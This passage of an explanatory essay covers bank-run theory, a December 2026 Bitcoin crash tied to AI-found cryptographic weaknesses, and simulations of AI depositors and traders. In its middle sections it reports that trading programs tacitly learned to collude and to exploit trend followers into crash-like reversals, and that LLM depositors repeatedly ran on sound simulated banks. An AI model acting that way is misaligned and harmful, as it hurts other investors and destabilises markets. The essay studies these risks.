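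The result depends on two assumptions that a real bank might not meet. The first is that everybody reads the forecast. If it reaches fewer than about 71% of the patient depositors, even a forecast of 100% cannot empty the bank. The second is that depositors treat the forecast as information about the bank without asking how the forecaster arrived at it. Depositors who knew the loans were sound and trusted each other to stay would ignore even a forecast of 100%.

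The effect also depends on how much depositors' cutoffs differ. With cutoffs spread from 10% to 90%, one extra percentage point in the forecast makes a little under 1% of all depositors leave. If the cutoffs all lay between 45% and 55%, one extra point would make 7.5% leave, and a bank that looked safe at a forecast of 45% would fail at 53%.

### When everyone knows that everyone has seen it

The bank example above leaves out what depositors believe about one another. The standard model that includes these beliefs is the regime-change game, which economists use for bank runs, attacks on currencies and political revolts. The bank's strength, θ, is the share of depositors who must withdraw to bring it down. Each depositor sees a private signal and a public signal of θ, both with errors that follow a bell curve, and withdraws if she thinks the bank is likely enough to fail.

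A signal's precision is one divided by the square of its typical error (its standard deviation). Write a for the precision of the public signal and b for that of the private ones. The game has a single outcome for every possible public signal only if

a ÷ √b ≤ √(2π), or about 2.51.

The number comes from the condition for a run threshold θ*. The depositor whose signal is exactly on the borderline must be indifferent, and the share of depositors with worse signals must be exactly enough to bring down a bank of strength θ*. Combining the two conditions gives

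(a ÷ √b) × θ* = Φ⁻¹(θ*) + a constant,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, and the constant depends on the public signal and on how much depositors lose if they wait too long. The left side is a straight line with slope a ÷ √b. The right side is a curve whose slope is never below √(2π), because the bell curve is at most 1/√(2π) high. A line that is less steep than the curve everywhere crosses it once. A steeper line can cross it three times.

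| Typical error of private signals | Typical error of public signal | a ÷ √b | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.1 | One |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | One, but only just |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | Several |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | One |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4 | Several |

In the third row, the public signal indicates that half the depositors would have to leave to bring the bank down, and depositors withdraw if they think failure is more likely than not. Practically any bank survives in one equilibrium and fails in another, much like with the forecasts of 0% and 100% in the previous example. With the signals in the fourth row, the only threshold is a strength of 0.5.

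A public signal is a much better guide than a private one to what other depositors think. So publishing a sharper forecast can remove the single threshold that made the run predictable, even though everyone knows more about the bank. Sharper private information has the opposite effect (see the third and fourth rows). By this reasoning, an accurate AI forecast is safer if each depositor gets a slightly different version.

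### Prices turn private forecasts into public ones

Market prices may make private forecasts public. *Crises and Prices* (2006), by the economists George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning, adds a financial market to the game. Before deciding whether to attack, people trade an asset whose value depends on θ. Those with favorable private signals buy and those with unfavorable ones sell, so the price reflects what they all know, plus some noise from people who trade for other reasons. Everyone can see the price, which makes it a public signal.

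In the basic version of the model, the price's typical error as a signal is proportional to the square of the private signals' typical error. Suppose the private error is 0.10 and the price's error is 0.20. The ratio of the private error to the square of the price's error is then 2.5, and there is a single outcome. If better models halve the private error to 0.05, the price's error falls by three quarters, also to 0.05. The ratio rises eightfold, to 20, and several outcomes become possible. If the public signal were instead a newspaper report with a fixed error of 0.20, the same improvement in private signals would halve the ratio to 1.25.

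A bank's shareholders and lenders trade on what they know, and its depositors watch the share price. This weakens the case for giving each depositor a private forecast. In March 2023, listed banks were far more likely to suffer a run than unlisted ones, which fits this mechanism, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

Laboratory evidence suggests that the theory exaggerates the difference between public and private information. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had people play a game modelled on a currency attack. Each player chose between a safe payment and an attack that paid only if enough others joined. In some sessions all players saw the same exact number for the state of the economy, and in others each saw a slightly different number.

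In theory, the sessions with exact common information could have had almost any outcome. In practice, players settled on a threshold in both kinds of session, and the threshold was about equally predictable in each. With common information, players coordinated somewhat more often on the outcome that was best for the group, which in their game was attacking. Depositors as a group do best by staying, so if the finding carries over to them, a public forecast might produce fewer runs.

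But the players made the same kind of choice many times and learned from the results, whereas depositors seldom experience more than one bank run. The stakes were also small.

### Bitcoin in December 2026

Bitcoin is a digital currency that protects coins with elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that have so far been too hard for computers to solve. In early December 2026 its price fell by about 30% in three days, after the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

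The prices below come from Berkowitz (2026), *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*; Torpey (2026), *Cloudflare CEO's Encryption Warning Sparks Bitcoin Crash*; and Daodu (2026), *Was Bitcoin's Crash Driven More by Leverage Than Direct Selling?* These articles use different price sources, so small gaps between the figures mean little.

| Date | Price | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November | $59,166 | Rumours that AI could break encryption |
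| 1 December | $61,243 (peak) | Anthropic had published an attack on newer, "lattice" cryptography the day before |
| 2 December | $58,857 (close) | US agencies' warning, backed by eight technology companies |
| 3 December | about $50,900 (low) | The head of the internet company Cloudflare had posted about the findings overnight |
| 4 December | fell about 10% in 30 minutes | Wave of forced sales in the evening |
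| 5 December | about $40,811 (low), $43,023 (close) | Joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 6 December | $46,391 (close) | |
| 7 December | $47,398 | |

Almost all of the fall came before the joint statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. The two companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. ifeng's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), citing the news site CoinDesk, reported that the price then rose from about $41,400 to $44,600. By 7 December it had regained a little over a third of what it had lost since the 2nd.

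People knew little on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies described discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some used in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Nobody had named an affected algorithm by 7 December, and there was no public evidence that Bitcoin's cryptography was affected.

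Others filled the gap with guesses, as Sabin (2026) describes in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*. When someone asked what the discoveries affected, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told his followers to assume that anything using elliptic curves was affected. He later deleted another post and wrote that there was still time.

The case partly resembles a forecast-triggered crash, because only people's knowledge of the mathematics had changed that week. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the joint statement, in which the companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". But the AI models had made a mathematical discovery, not a forecast about Bitcoin. Humans who had not seen the discovery forecast that thieves would one day be able to take people's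 coins, and nobody outside the companies and the government can yet judge whether that forecast is accurate.

All three triggers may have been at work. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the price a "prediction market" on whether Bitcoin's developers would upgrade its cryptography in time. On that view, the fall was a forecast of value. According to ifeng, the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about two million bitcoins are in wallets that would be exposed if someone learned to work out private keys from public ones.

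There was also plenty of information for forecasting trades. As in the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, exchanges were automatically closing the positions of traders who had borrowed to buy. Berkowitz reports that more than 500,000 traders had suffered forced sales by early on 5 December. Anyone who knew this could expect more selling at lower prices, although there is no direct evidence that people sold ahead of it.

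Daodu reports that, on the exchanges tracked by the trading firm DWF Labs, sellers in a hurry sold $10.2 billion more Bitcoin futures than buyers in a hurry bought, compared with a gap of $113 million for the coins themselves. The crypto exchange Bitfinex found gaps of $8.3 billion for futures and $349 million for coins. Daodu warns that the larger gaps in futures do not prove that borrowing caused the crash. Owners of coins may have sold futures to protect themselves, and the totals also include forced sales. The two firms also covered different exchanges.

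A self-fulfilling forecast is the hardest to rule out. Bitcoin pays no interest or dividends, so it has no fundamental value of the kind that shares and loans have. People hold it because they expect others to want it later. If enough of them stop expecting that, the price stays low whether or not anyone breaks the cryptography. So even a lasting fall would not show that the forecast was correct.

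Other events also make it difficult to say how much of the fall the warning caused. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that by 5 December the price was about half its 4 November level. That puts the 4 November price at around $82,000, so more than half of the month's fall came before the agencies issued their warning. Mawson's *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (2026) cites the theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty over American regulation and the prospect of higher interest rates.

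On 2 December someone also moved 200 bitcoins out of wallets that had been idle for 17 years. This fed the fear of an attack, but Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, thinks it was more likely a long-standing owner looking for better security. In Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026), the head of research at the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to the warning. The timing supports this, but the warning's role is less clear for the following evening, when the price dropped 10% in half an hour and forced sales were under way.

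Almost everyone in the market saw the warning and knew that others had seen it, but it contained hardly any information about Bitcoin. The regime-change game does not distinguish between how public a signal is and how precise it is. The formula measures only a public signal's precision, so it would give this warning little weight.

If the warning leads Bitcoin's developers to upgrade in time, no theft will happen, and the warning will look exaggerated. Sabin worries that fewer people will then believe the next warning.

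### A false report that lasted minutes

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% within a couple of minutes, briefly wiping out more than $130 billion of market value. The agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices returned to their earlier level within about five minutes of the post.

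This forecast was about value and had no basis, so the whole fall reversed. It did so quickly because reporters in the building could see that there had been no explosion. The market move set off by the false tariff report of April 2025 took longer to reverse because only the White House could confirm or deny the report.

In December 2026 the companies and the government were withholding the facts that would have shown whether the threat was real, because publishing them might have helped attackers. So Bitcoin holders could not check the threat within minutes or even days, and traders who had borrowed to buy could not wait that long.

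## Do AI systems withdraw or sell at the same time?

Thousands of depositors may ask the same AI model about their bank and get the same answer, but a run follows only if many of them withdraw at about the same time. AI agents that move money for their users might act together more often than people do, or less often. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which AI systems play depositors or traders.

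### Fifteen AI depositors and one bank

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) introduces FRAIL, a test in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play a longer version of Diamond and Dybvig's game.

The bank has 15 depositors, who hold 15 units of money between them. It starts with 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 if the bank keeps it to the end and 0.85 if the bank sells it early. Over 12 rounds, a depositor can take out its money at face value, or leave it in and receive 1.114 per unit at the end if the bank survives. The bank can pay out at most 3.75 units a round. If it fails, it sells everything at the low price and the remaining depositors share the proceeds.

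Once its cash runs out, the bank has to sell about 1.18 units of assets to pay out one unit. Those assets would have been worth 1.33 at the end, while the withdrawal reduces the bank's debts by only 1.114. Each withdrawal therefore shrinks the bank's safety margin, and the bank fails once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units. A depositor who stays gains 0.114 per unit if the bank survives and gets back at most 0.84 per unit if it fails. Ignoring the option to leave later, staying is worthwhile if the bank's chance of survival is above about 59%.

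In each round, the depositors see the bank's cash, its assets and the total withdrawn by the end of the previous round. They cannot talk to one another. Each one replies with a probability of withdrawing, and a computer uses that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdraws.

Fu and colleagues ran this game five times with each of seven models. The bank was sound and nobody told the AI depositors to cause trouble, but the bank failed in 27 of the 35 games (77%).

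They also tested a borrower with eight lenders whose loans fall due on different dates, much like the firms in He and Xiong's model. The borrower defaulted in 83% of the games, and 26 of the 29 defaults came before the fourth of seven rounds, when its first assets pay out.

The table shows how many games out of five the bank or borrower survived. The middle column gives the results when depositors could form a coalition, which the next part explains.

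| Model | Bank, no agreement | Bank, depositor coalition | Borrower, no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

DeepSeek never caused the bank to fail when it played the depositors, but it always caused the borrower to fail when it played the lenders. A model's behaviour in one kind of run is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

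Fu and colleagues deliberately chose numbers for which the bank could either survive or fail, so the 77% doesn't estimate how often real banks would fail. When they gave four of the models a stronger bank, it still failed in 17 games out of 20, although by the same arithmetic depositors would have had to withdraw about 11.5 of the 15 units to cause this. The instructions included a reminder that heavy withdrawals can be a sign of higher risk, which may have contributed to the failures. Each model also played only five games, so a model whose bank failed every time could still have a true survival rate as high as 43%.

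Fu and colleagues did not run the game with people, so the results cannot show whether AI depositors run more readily than human ones. In each game, one model played every depositor, as if all of a bank's customers used the same AI. The depositors also had no forecast. The bank failed because they guarded against one another's withdrawals, so the experiment is closer to a self-fulfilling forecast than to a correct forecast of bad loans.

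### Promising to stay

Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for depositors to promise to leave their money in the bank. The software enforces the promise in all three.

- **Paid commitments.** The bank offers a bonus to chosen depositors who agree to stay for a set time. They cannot back out, and they receive the bonus only if the bank survives.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank asks depositors to sign a promise to stay, without a bonus. A depositor who signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
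- **Depositor coalitions.** Depositors form a group themselves. Joining locks up a member's money. Members can see how much the group holds and can vote to announce the total to outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and a member who leaves cannot rejoin.

| Scheme | Bank failures | Borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 77% | 83% |
| Paid commitments | 46% | 49% |
| Unpaid agreements | 29% | 37% |
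| Coalitions | 26% | 43% |

Paying depositors bonuses worked least well. The bank owes each bonus as soon as it promises it, so it can afford only a few. Depositors committed 8.9 units on average under the paid scheme, compared with 11.9 in coalitions.

Early promises mattered most. When participants had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of games ended well, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since the bank fails only if more than 8.48 units are withdrawn. It is therefore safe if depositors lock up the other 6.52 units, or about 43%, for the whole game. Locking up money protects the bank in the same way as Diamond and Dybvig's limit on withdrawals, except that depositors impose the limit on themselves.

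Coalitions also affected depositors who had promised nothing. Their average stated chance of withdrawing stayed near 20% with coalitions but rose towards 53% with no agreement. However, a model that is more inclined to stay may also be more inclined to commit, so some of the link between early promises and survival may come from the model rather than the promises. The two GPT models got almost no benefit from coalitions.

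### AI depositors in place of people

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* instead studies how talk among human customers spread a run in March 2023, using AI depositors to stand in for those customers.

Simulated depositors differ in their tolerance for risk and in how much weight they give to the bank's condition and to what others say. A language model reads a depositor's description and the latest news, then decides whether to withdraw or stay. It can also write a post for other depositors to read. A few depositors have far more connections than the rest, a pattern the researchers, Shreshth Rajan and Christopher Ruaño, based on Twitter activity in March 2023. They compared the model's decisions with those of people in a laboratory bank-run game. The unmodified model reproduced the main patterns, and their attempts to tune it made it less realistic.

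With the bank's condition held fixed, more connections between depositors made runs faster and more likely. When customers of different banks could influence one another, the risk of failure stayed low up to a point and then jumped.

Rajan and Ruaño also simulated SVB, First Republic and a third regional bank. In the simulation, uninsured depositors withdrew at substantially higher rates than insured ones, as they did in reality, and the banks failed in the right order. Matching the order is a weak test, because three banks have only six possible orders. The language model's training data may also have included accounts of March 2023, so it could be repeating history instead of predicting it. Rajan and Ruaño call the work a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

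### Two kinds of AI investor

The kind of AI also matters. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment fund whose customers can cash out early, and compared language models with Q-learning programs as the investors. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and usually repeating the best one.

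The study measured fragility by how many investors left while the economy was still strong, according to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview (2025). The Q-learning investors coordinated well but cashed out too often when the fund's investments might default. The language models worked out the logic of the game but made different predictions about each other's choices, which made the group less coordinated and harder to forecast.

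Such differences might slow a run but not necessarily prevent it. In FRAIL the bank needs more than two fifths of the money to stay, and it can fail even if depositors leave in different rounds for different reasons.

### Speculators who plan ahead

Itay Goldstein, who helped develop the run-threshold model, has also studied AI traders with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. His *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) summarises two of their experiments.

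In the first, several Q-learning programs received information about an asset's value and traded on it. Without communicating, they often learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing fully, which would have meant taking most of the profit from one another. They learned to do this when others did very little random trading or a lot of it, but not in between.

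When there was little random trading, the programs learned that an aggressive trade would push the price past a certain level, after which the others would trade aggressively too. When there was a lot of random trading, they stopped trading aggressively after some bad luck. Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less of the speculators' information.

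In the second experiment, the programs could also plan by estimating how a trade today would change the market they faced tomorrow. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with two other important groups. Positive-feedback investors, or trend followers, buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs would normally correct a wrong price, but they have limited money. Knowledge at Wharton publicised the research in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

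Suppose a share is trading at £100 when the speculators learn that it is worth £110. They all buy, at £107 on average. The rising price attracts trend followers, who push it well above £110. The speculators then sell to them at £114 on average, and the price drops back to £110. The speculators make £7 a share, £4 of it from the trend followers, who paid £114 for something worth £110, and £3 from the people who sold at £107. After bad news, the price can fall too far and then recover in the same way.

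This is hard for speculators to keep up. Once the price is far above £110, each would do best to sell before the others, which would end the scheme. If one of them deviates early and the price never rises far, the others have little means of punishing it. Without communicating, the programs overcame both problems by learning rules tied to the price, so that a move to an unexpected level changed how they all traded. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein describes the end of the process as a "crash-like reversal".

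The result depends on heavy trend following, because without it nobody buys at £114. The limits on arbitrageurs' money also matter, since arbitrageurs with enough money would sell as soon as the price passed £110. Programs that could not plan did not produce this pattern.

This experiment is the closest of the group to a forecast-triggered crash, because the speculators' information is correct. That information justifies part of the price change, and the rest reverses. The experiment also resembles predatory trading, except that the victims are following a trend instead of being forced to sell.

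Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because AI programs do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That may be true, but the simulated market is still a simplification. The programs are trained repeatedly against the same types of trader, whereas real trend followers who keep losing money may stop following trends.

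### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

An experiment from the Federal Reserve found that AI traders herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of human traders. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader counted as herding if it ignored its hint and copied the others.

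In the study, the language models relied mostly on their own private information and made more rational decisions than the people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But the models could be made to copy others when they were told to maximise profit and copying was the profitable choice.

This experiment gives each trader a different hint, so traders who trust their own information act differently. A thousand traders who all get their hint from the same AI forecast and trust it can sell at the same moment without copying one another.

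Language models did chase trends in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which had them trade with one another in a simulated auction. The models predicted that recent price changes would continue. They also tended to sell investments that had gained and keep those that had lost, a human habit called the disposition effect. Their trading produced price bubbles like those in well-known experiments with people, and changing the models' instructions made the bubbles larger or smaller.

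The two findings can both be true, because the auction had no private hints and the traders had to form their expectations from past prices. The second finding matters more for Dou and Goldstein's work, because if many investors use language models that follow recent prices to trade for them, the market will contain more of the trend followers whom speculators who plan ahead can exploit.

### Calm in small shocks, worse in large ones

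The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make small shocks milder and large ones more severe. They use a global game, the type of model used to derive the run threshold, in which each financial firm's AI decides whether to stay or run.

After a small shock, the AI systems recognise that prices are too low and that other firms are likely to stay, so buying is profitable and stops prices from falling further. After a large shock, they recognise that other firms are likely to run, and the firm that sells first loses least. They reach this conclusion much faster than people would, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks might take minutes or hours.

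The earlier example of a bank that pays early withdrawers $1.10 shows how better information can have both effects. A quarter of its depositors need their money early, and the others withdraw if they think the investment has less than an 80% chance of succeeding. The bank runs out of money if more than 91% of depositors withdraw. Suppose the cutoff stays at 80% while the largest error in depositors' estimates falls from 10 percentage points to one.

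| True chance of success | Share withdrawing, errors up to 10 points | Share withdrawing, errors up to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 25% |
| 85% | 44% | 25% |
| 75% | 81% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% |

Better estimates help at 85%, because nobody leaves by mistake, but they cause the bank to close at 75%. With poor estimates, the bank stayed open at 75% because a quarter of the patient depositors wrongly thought it was above the threshold.

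The argument depends on AI systems being good at pursuing the firm's goal and at predicting one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), a column published on the website Naked Capitalism, makes a similar case and describes AI as "a rational maximising agent that executes the tasks assigned to it". The language models in the experiments above only partly fit that description. They withdrew from sound banks, followed price trends and disagreed about what others would do. Random mistakes may make the change at the threshold less sharp, as human mistakes do, but if all the models make the same mistake, they could start a run on a bank that is above the threshold.

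### Would a mix of models help?

Suppose 100 trading firms each use AI to decide whether to buy or sell £1 million of shares. If their decisions are unrelated, most buying and selling cancels out, and the typical gap between the two is about £10 million. If all the firms use the same model and the same data, the gap is £100 million.

| How often any two firms trade the same way | Typical gap between buying and selling |
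|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated decisions) | £10 million |
| 62.5% | £51 million |
| 75% | £71 million |
| 100% (identical decisions) | £100 million |

Using a variety of AI models makes them less likely to withdraw or sell at the same time, but a small amount of agreement between them brings back much of the risk. Two models from different companies may still have learned from much the same text and may read the same news.

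FRAIL gives some reason to think that a mix of models could protect a bank. Almost none of the depositors run by DeepSeek withdrew. If DeepSeek had run seven of the 15 depositors and they had stayed, the other eight could all have left without bringing the bank down. But Fu and colleagues did not test a mix, and DeepSeek's depositors never saw eight others leave. They might have withdrawn too if they had.

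A mix of models mainly protects against shared errors. If one model misreads a bank's accounts, another may read them correctly, so fewer depositors act on the mistake. When a bank's loans really are bad, good models should agree, whoever built them. A supervisor could therefore require every firm to use a different model and still face a wave of selling after a correct forecast.

### How much do AI agents trade today?

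The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that firms make little use of AI for autonomous trading.

According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, 80% of about 100 surveyed firms said they use AI agents, but only 2% said they give them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself.

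Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and found that 30% use AI agents and another 25% are testing them. The agents mostly find information, draft documents and write software, but some groups use them for tasks related to trading. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly use generative AI.

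These figures exclude the high-frequency programs that already do much of the trading in shares and futures, because those programs mostly follow rules that people wrote. A ban on autonomous trading also does not stop people from acting together. If traders at 50 firms read similar AI analysis and each approves the sale it recommends, the market still receives 50 sell orders at about the same time, slightly later than if the AI systems had traded on their own.

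Firms also share suppliers. In the British survey, outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and three suppliers account for 79% of reported cloud and computing arrangements. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood the systems they buy. A faulty update from one supplier could make many firms miscalculate their risks on the same day.

The surveys cover only financial firms, so they do not count deposits moved by customers' own AI agents. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA expects consumers to "soon gain agents that act on their behalf". An agent that looks for the best interest rate and checks each bank's safety would have good reason to move uninsured money after a bad forecast, at any hour, even if its owner had not seen the news.

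## Which warning signals work, and how early?

A supervisor who wants to step in before AI agents or trading programs act together needs a signal that rises early enough before a crash or run to leave time to act, and that is right often enough for people to keep acting on it. Forecasts based on banks' accounts cannot predict when a run will start, but signals based on trades, prices and payments work over hours or minutes.

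### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a market has a flash crash on one trading day in 500, or about once every two years, and a detector raises an alarm on 99% of crash days and 1% of ordinary days. Out of 50,000 trading days, 100 have a crash and 49,900 do not. The detector catches 99 of the crashes and raises 499 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

More generally, let p be the share of days with a crash, s the share of crash days that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary days on which it raises a false alarm. Then

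chance that an alarm is right = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

| Crash days caught | Ordinary days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

When crashes are this rare, cutting false alarms improves a detector far more than catching the last few crashes. A detector that misses half of all crashes can still be better if it rarely goes off on ordinary days.

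The detector in the first row would raise about three alarms a year, which is tolerable if an alarm only prompts staff to check their screens but expensive if it stops trading. If two such detectors made unrelated mistakes, about 95% of the alarms they raised together would be right. But most detectors use the same prices and trading volumes, so the same busy days tend to set them all off.

### How VPIN works

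The best-known warning signal for flash crashes is VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. David Easley and Maureen O'Hara of Cornell University and Marcos López de Prado, then at the investment firm Tudor, developed it after the crash of 6 May 2010. They applied for a patent on the method and suggested that an exchange could offer a futures contract on VPIN.

Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. If a share trades at £100 and someone knows it is worth £95, a market maker who buys it from them at £99.50 loses £4.50. VPIN's developers call order flow toxic when it causes losses like this, and expect market makers to withdraw when it continues. People who have the same information trade in the same direction, so VPIN measures how one-sided trading has been.

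To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of equal time. A bucket usually holds one fiftieth of an average day's volume. It might take ten minutes to fill on a quiet afternoon and one minute after big news, so VPIN updates faster when trading is heavier.

The analyst then estimates how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers. The newer version of VPIN infers this from prices. It groups trades into small bars and compares the price change over each bar with the usual size of such changes:

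buy volume = bar volume × Φ(price change ÷ its standard deviation).

Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the price does not move, half the bar's volume counts as buying. If the price rises by one standard deviation, 84% does. The rest counts as selling.

Finally, the analyst takes the gap between buys and sells in each of the last n buckets, ignoring its direction, and divides the total by the volume traded. If each bucket holds V contracts,

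VPIN = sum of |buys − sells| ÷ (n × V).

The usual n is 50 buckets, which covers about a day's trading. VPIN is 0 if buying and selling balance in every bucket, and 1 if every bucket is entirely one-sided. The table uses only five buckets of 1,000 contracts, with one bar per bucket.

| Bucket | Price change, in standard deviations | Buys | Sells | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
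| 2 | +0.5 | 691 | 309 | 382 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 309 | 691 | 382 |
| 4 | −1 | 159 | 841 | 682 |
| 5 | −2 | 23 | 977 | 954 |

The gaps add up to 2,400 contracts out of 5,000, so VPIN is 0.48. The buying in the second bucket does not cancel the selling in the third, because VPIN uses only the size of each gap. The buy and sell figures come entirely from the price changes, so larger changes in either direction give a higher VPIN, whoever was trading.

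Users compare each reading with past ones and treat a value in, say, the top 1% as a warning, because a reading of 0.48 means little by itself.

### Did VPIN rise before the crash of 6 May 2010?

VPIN's developers wrote in 2011 that it entered the top 10% of its past values at 11:55 a.m. on the day of the crash and the top 5% at 1:08 p.m. They wrote that by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large selling program started, it was at its highest level in the history of the E-mini. López de Prado told Bloomberg that VPIN could have given two hours' notice that trouble was likely.

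Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. They agree that it was high just before the crash, at about 0.53. But it had been higher on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the days before the crash, so readings that high occurred about once a month. The newer version of VPIN had been higher on 49 earlier days. VPIN set a record on 6 May only after 3 p.m., when the crash was over.

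They also found that VPIN depends on where the first bucket starts. They moved the starting point 400 times, by 100 contracts each time, and got readings between 0.52 and 0.56 for 2:30 p.m. None of the 400 versions set a record before the crash.

VPIN's late record has a mechanical explanation. The original version of VPIN split trading into one-minute bars and counted each bar as all buying or all selling. Andersen and Bondarenko used buckets of 40,000 contracts. At the average pace of the three days before the crash, a bucket took about seven minutes to fill, so it held about seven bars, some counted as buying and some as selling. Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, buckets filled in less than a minute, so each one counted as completely one-sided. If each bar were labelled by a coin toss, the average gap between buying and selling would be 31% of the volume in a bucket of seven equal bars,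 50% with three bars and 100% with one. VPIN would therefore have soared that afternoon even if buyers and sellers had been evenly matched.

### Order flow, or just busy trading?

Volatile periods tend to follow volatile periods, so any measure that rises with volatility will appear to predict it. Andersen and Bondarenko therefore compared VPIN with simpler measures. They measured how much of the variation in the size of price moves over the next 50 buckets, roughly a day, each one explained by itself.

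| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| VPIN, original version | 8% |
| A control based only on the pattern of trading volume | 27% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 34% |
| VPIN, newer version | 39% |
| VIX | 78% |

The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month, forecast twice as well as the better version of VPIN. A control calculated like the original VPIN, but without information about who was buying or selling, did better than the original, so the buy and sell labels made the forecast worse.

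A second study, *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), used records that show which side started more than 99.95% of E-mini trades over five years. VPIN computed from these records tended to be high before calm periods, the opposite of what its developers had reported. The newer version of VPIN predicted volatility only because it misclassified trades, and its errors grew with volume and volatility. VPIN did not improve forecasts that already included current volume and volatility.

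In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012), a comment with the same title as the paper it answers, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara reply that their critics, Andersen and Bondarenko, "attack a methodology we do not advocate". They have also argued that isolated higher readings in the past are irrelevant, because VPIN stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko answer in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) that their published paper also covers the newer version of VPIN, and that they could not reproduce the sustained high. By their calculation, the original version stayed above its 95.3% level for the hour before the crash, but had done the same on 39 earlier days.

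VPIN's developers raise a more substantial objection, which is that high-frequency trading distorts the record of who started each trade. The person who starts a trade also may not be the informed one, since an informed trader can place a limit order and wait. So even correct labels of who started each trade may be a poor guide to informed trading. But the version based on prices still has to predict something that plain volatility does not.

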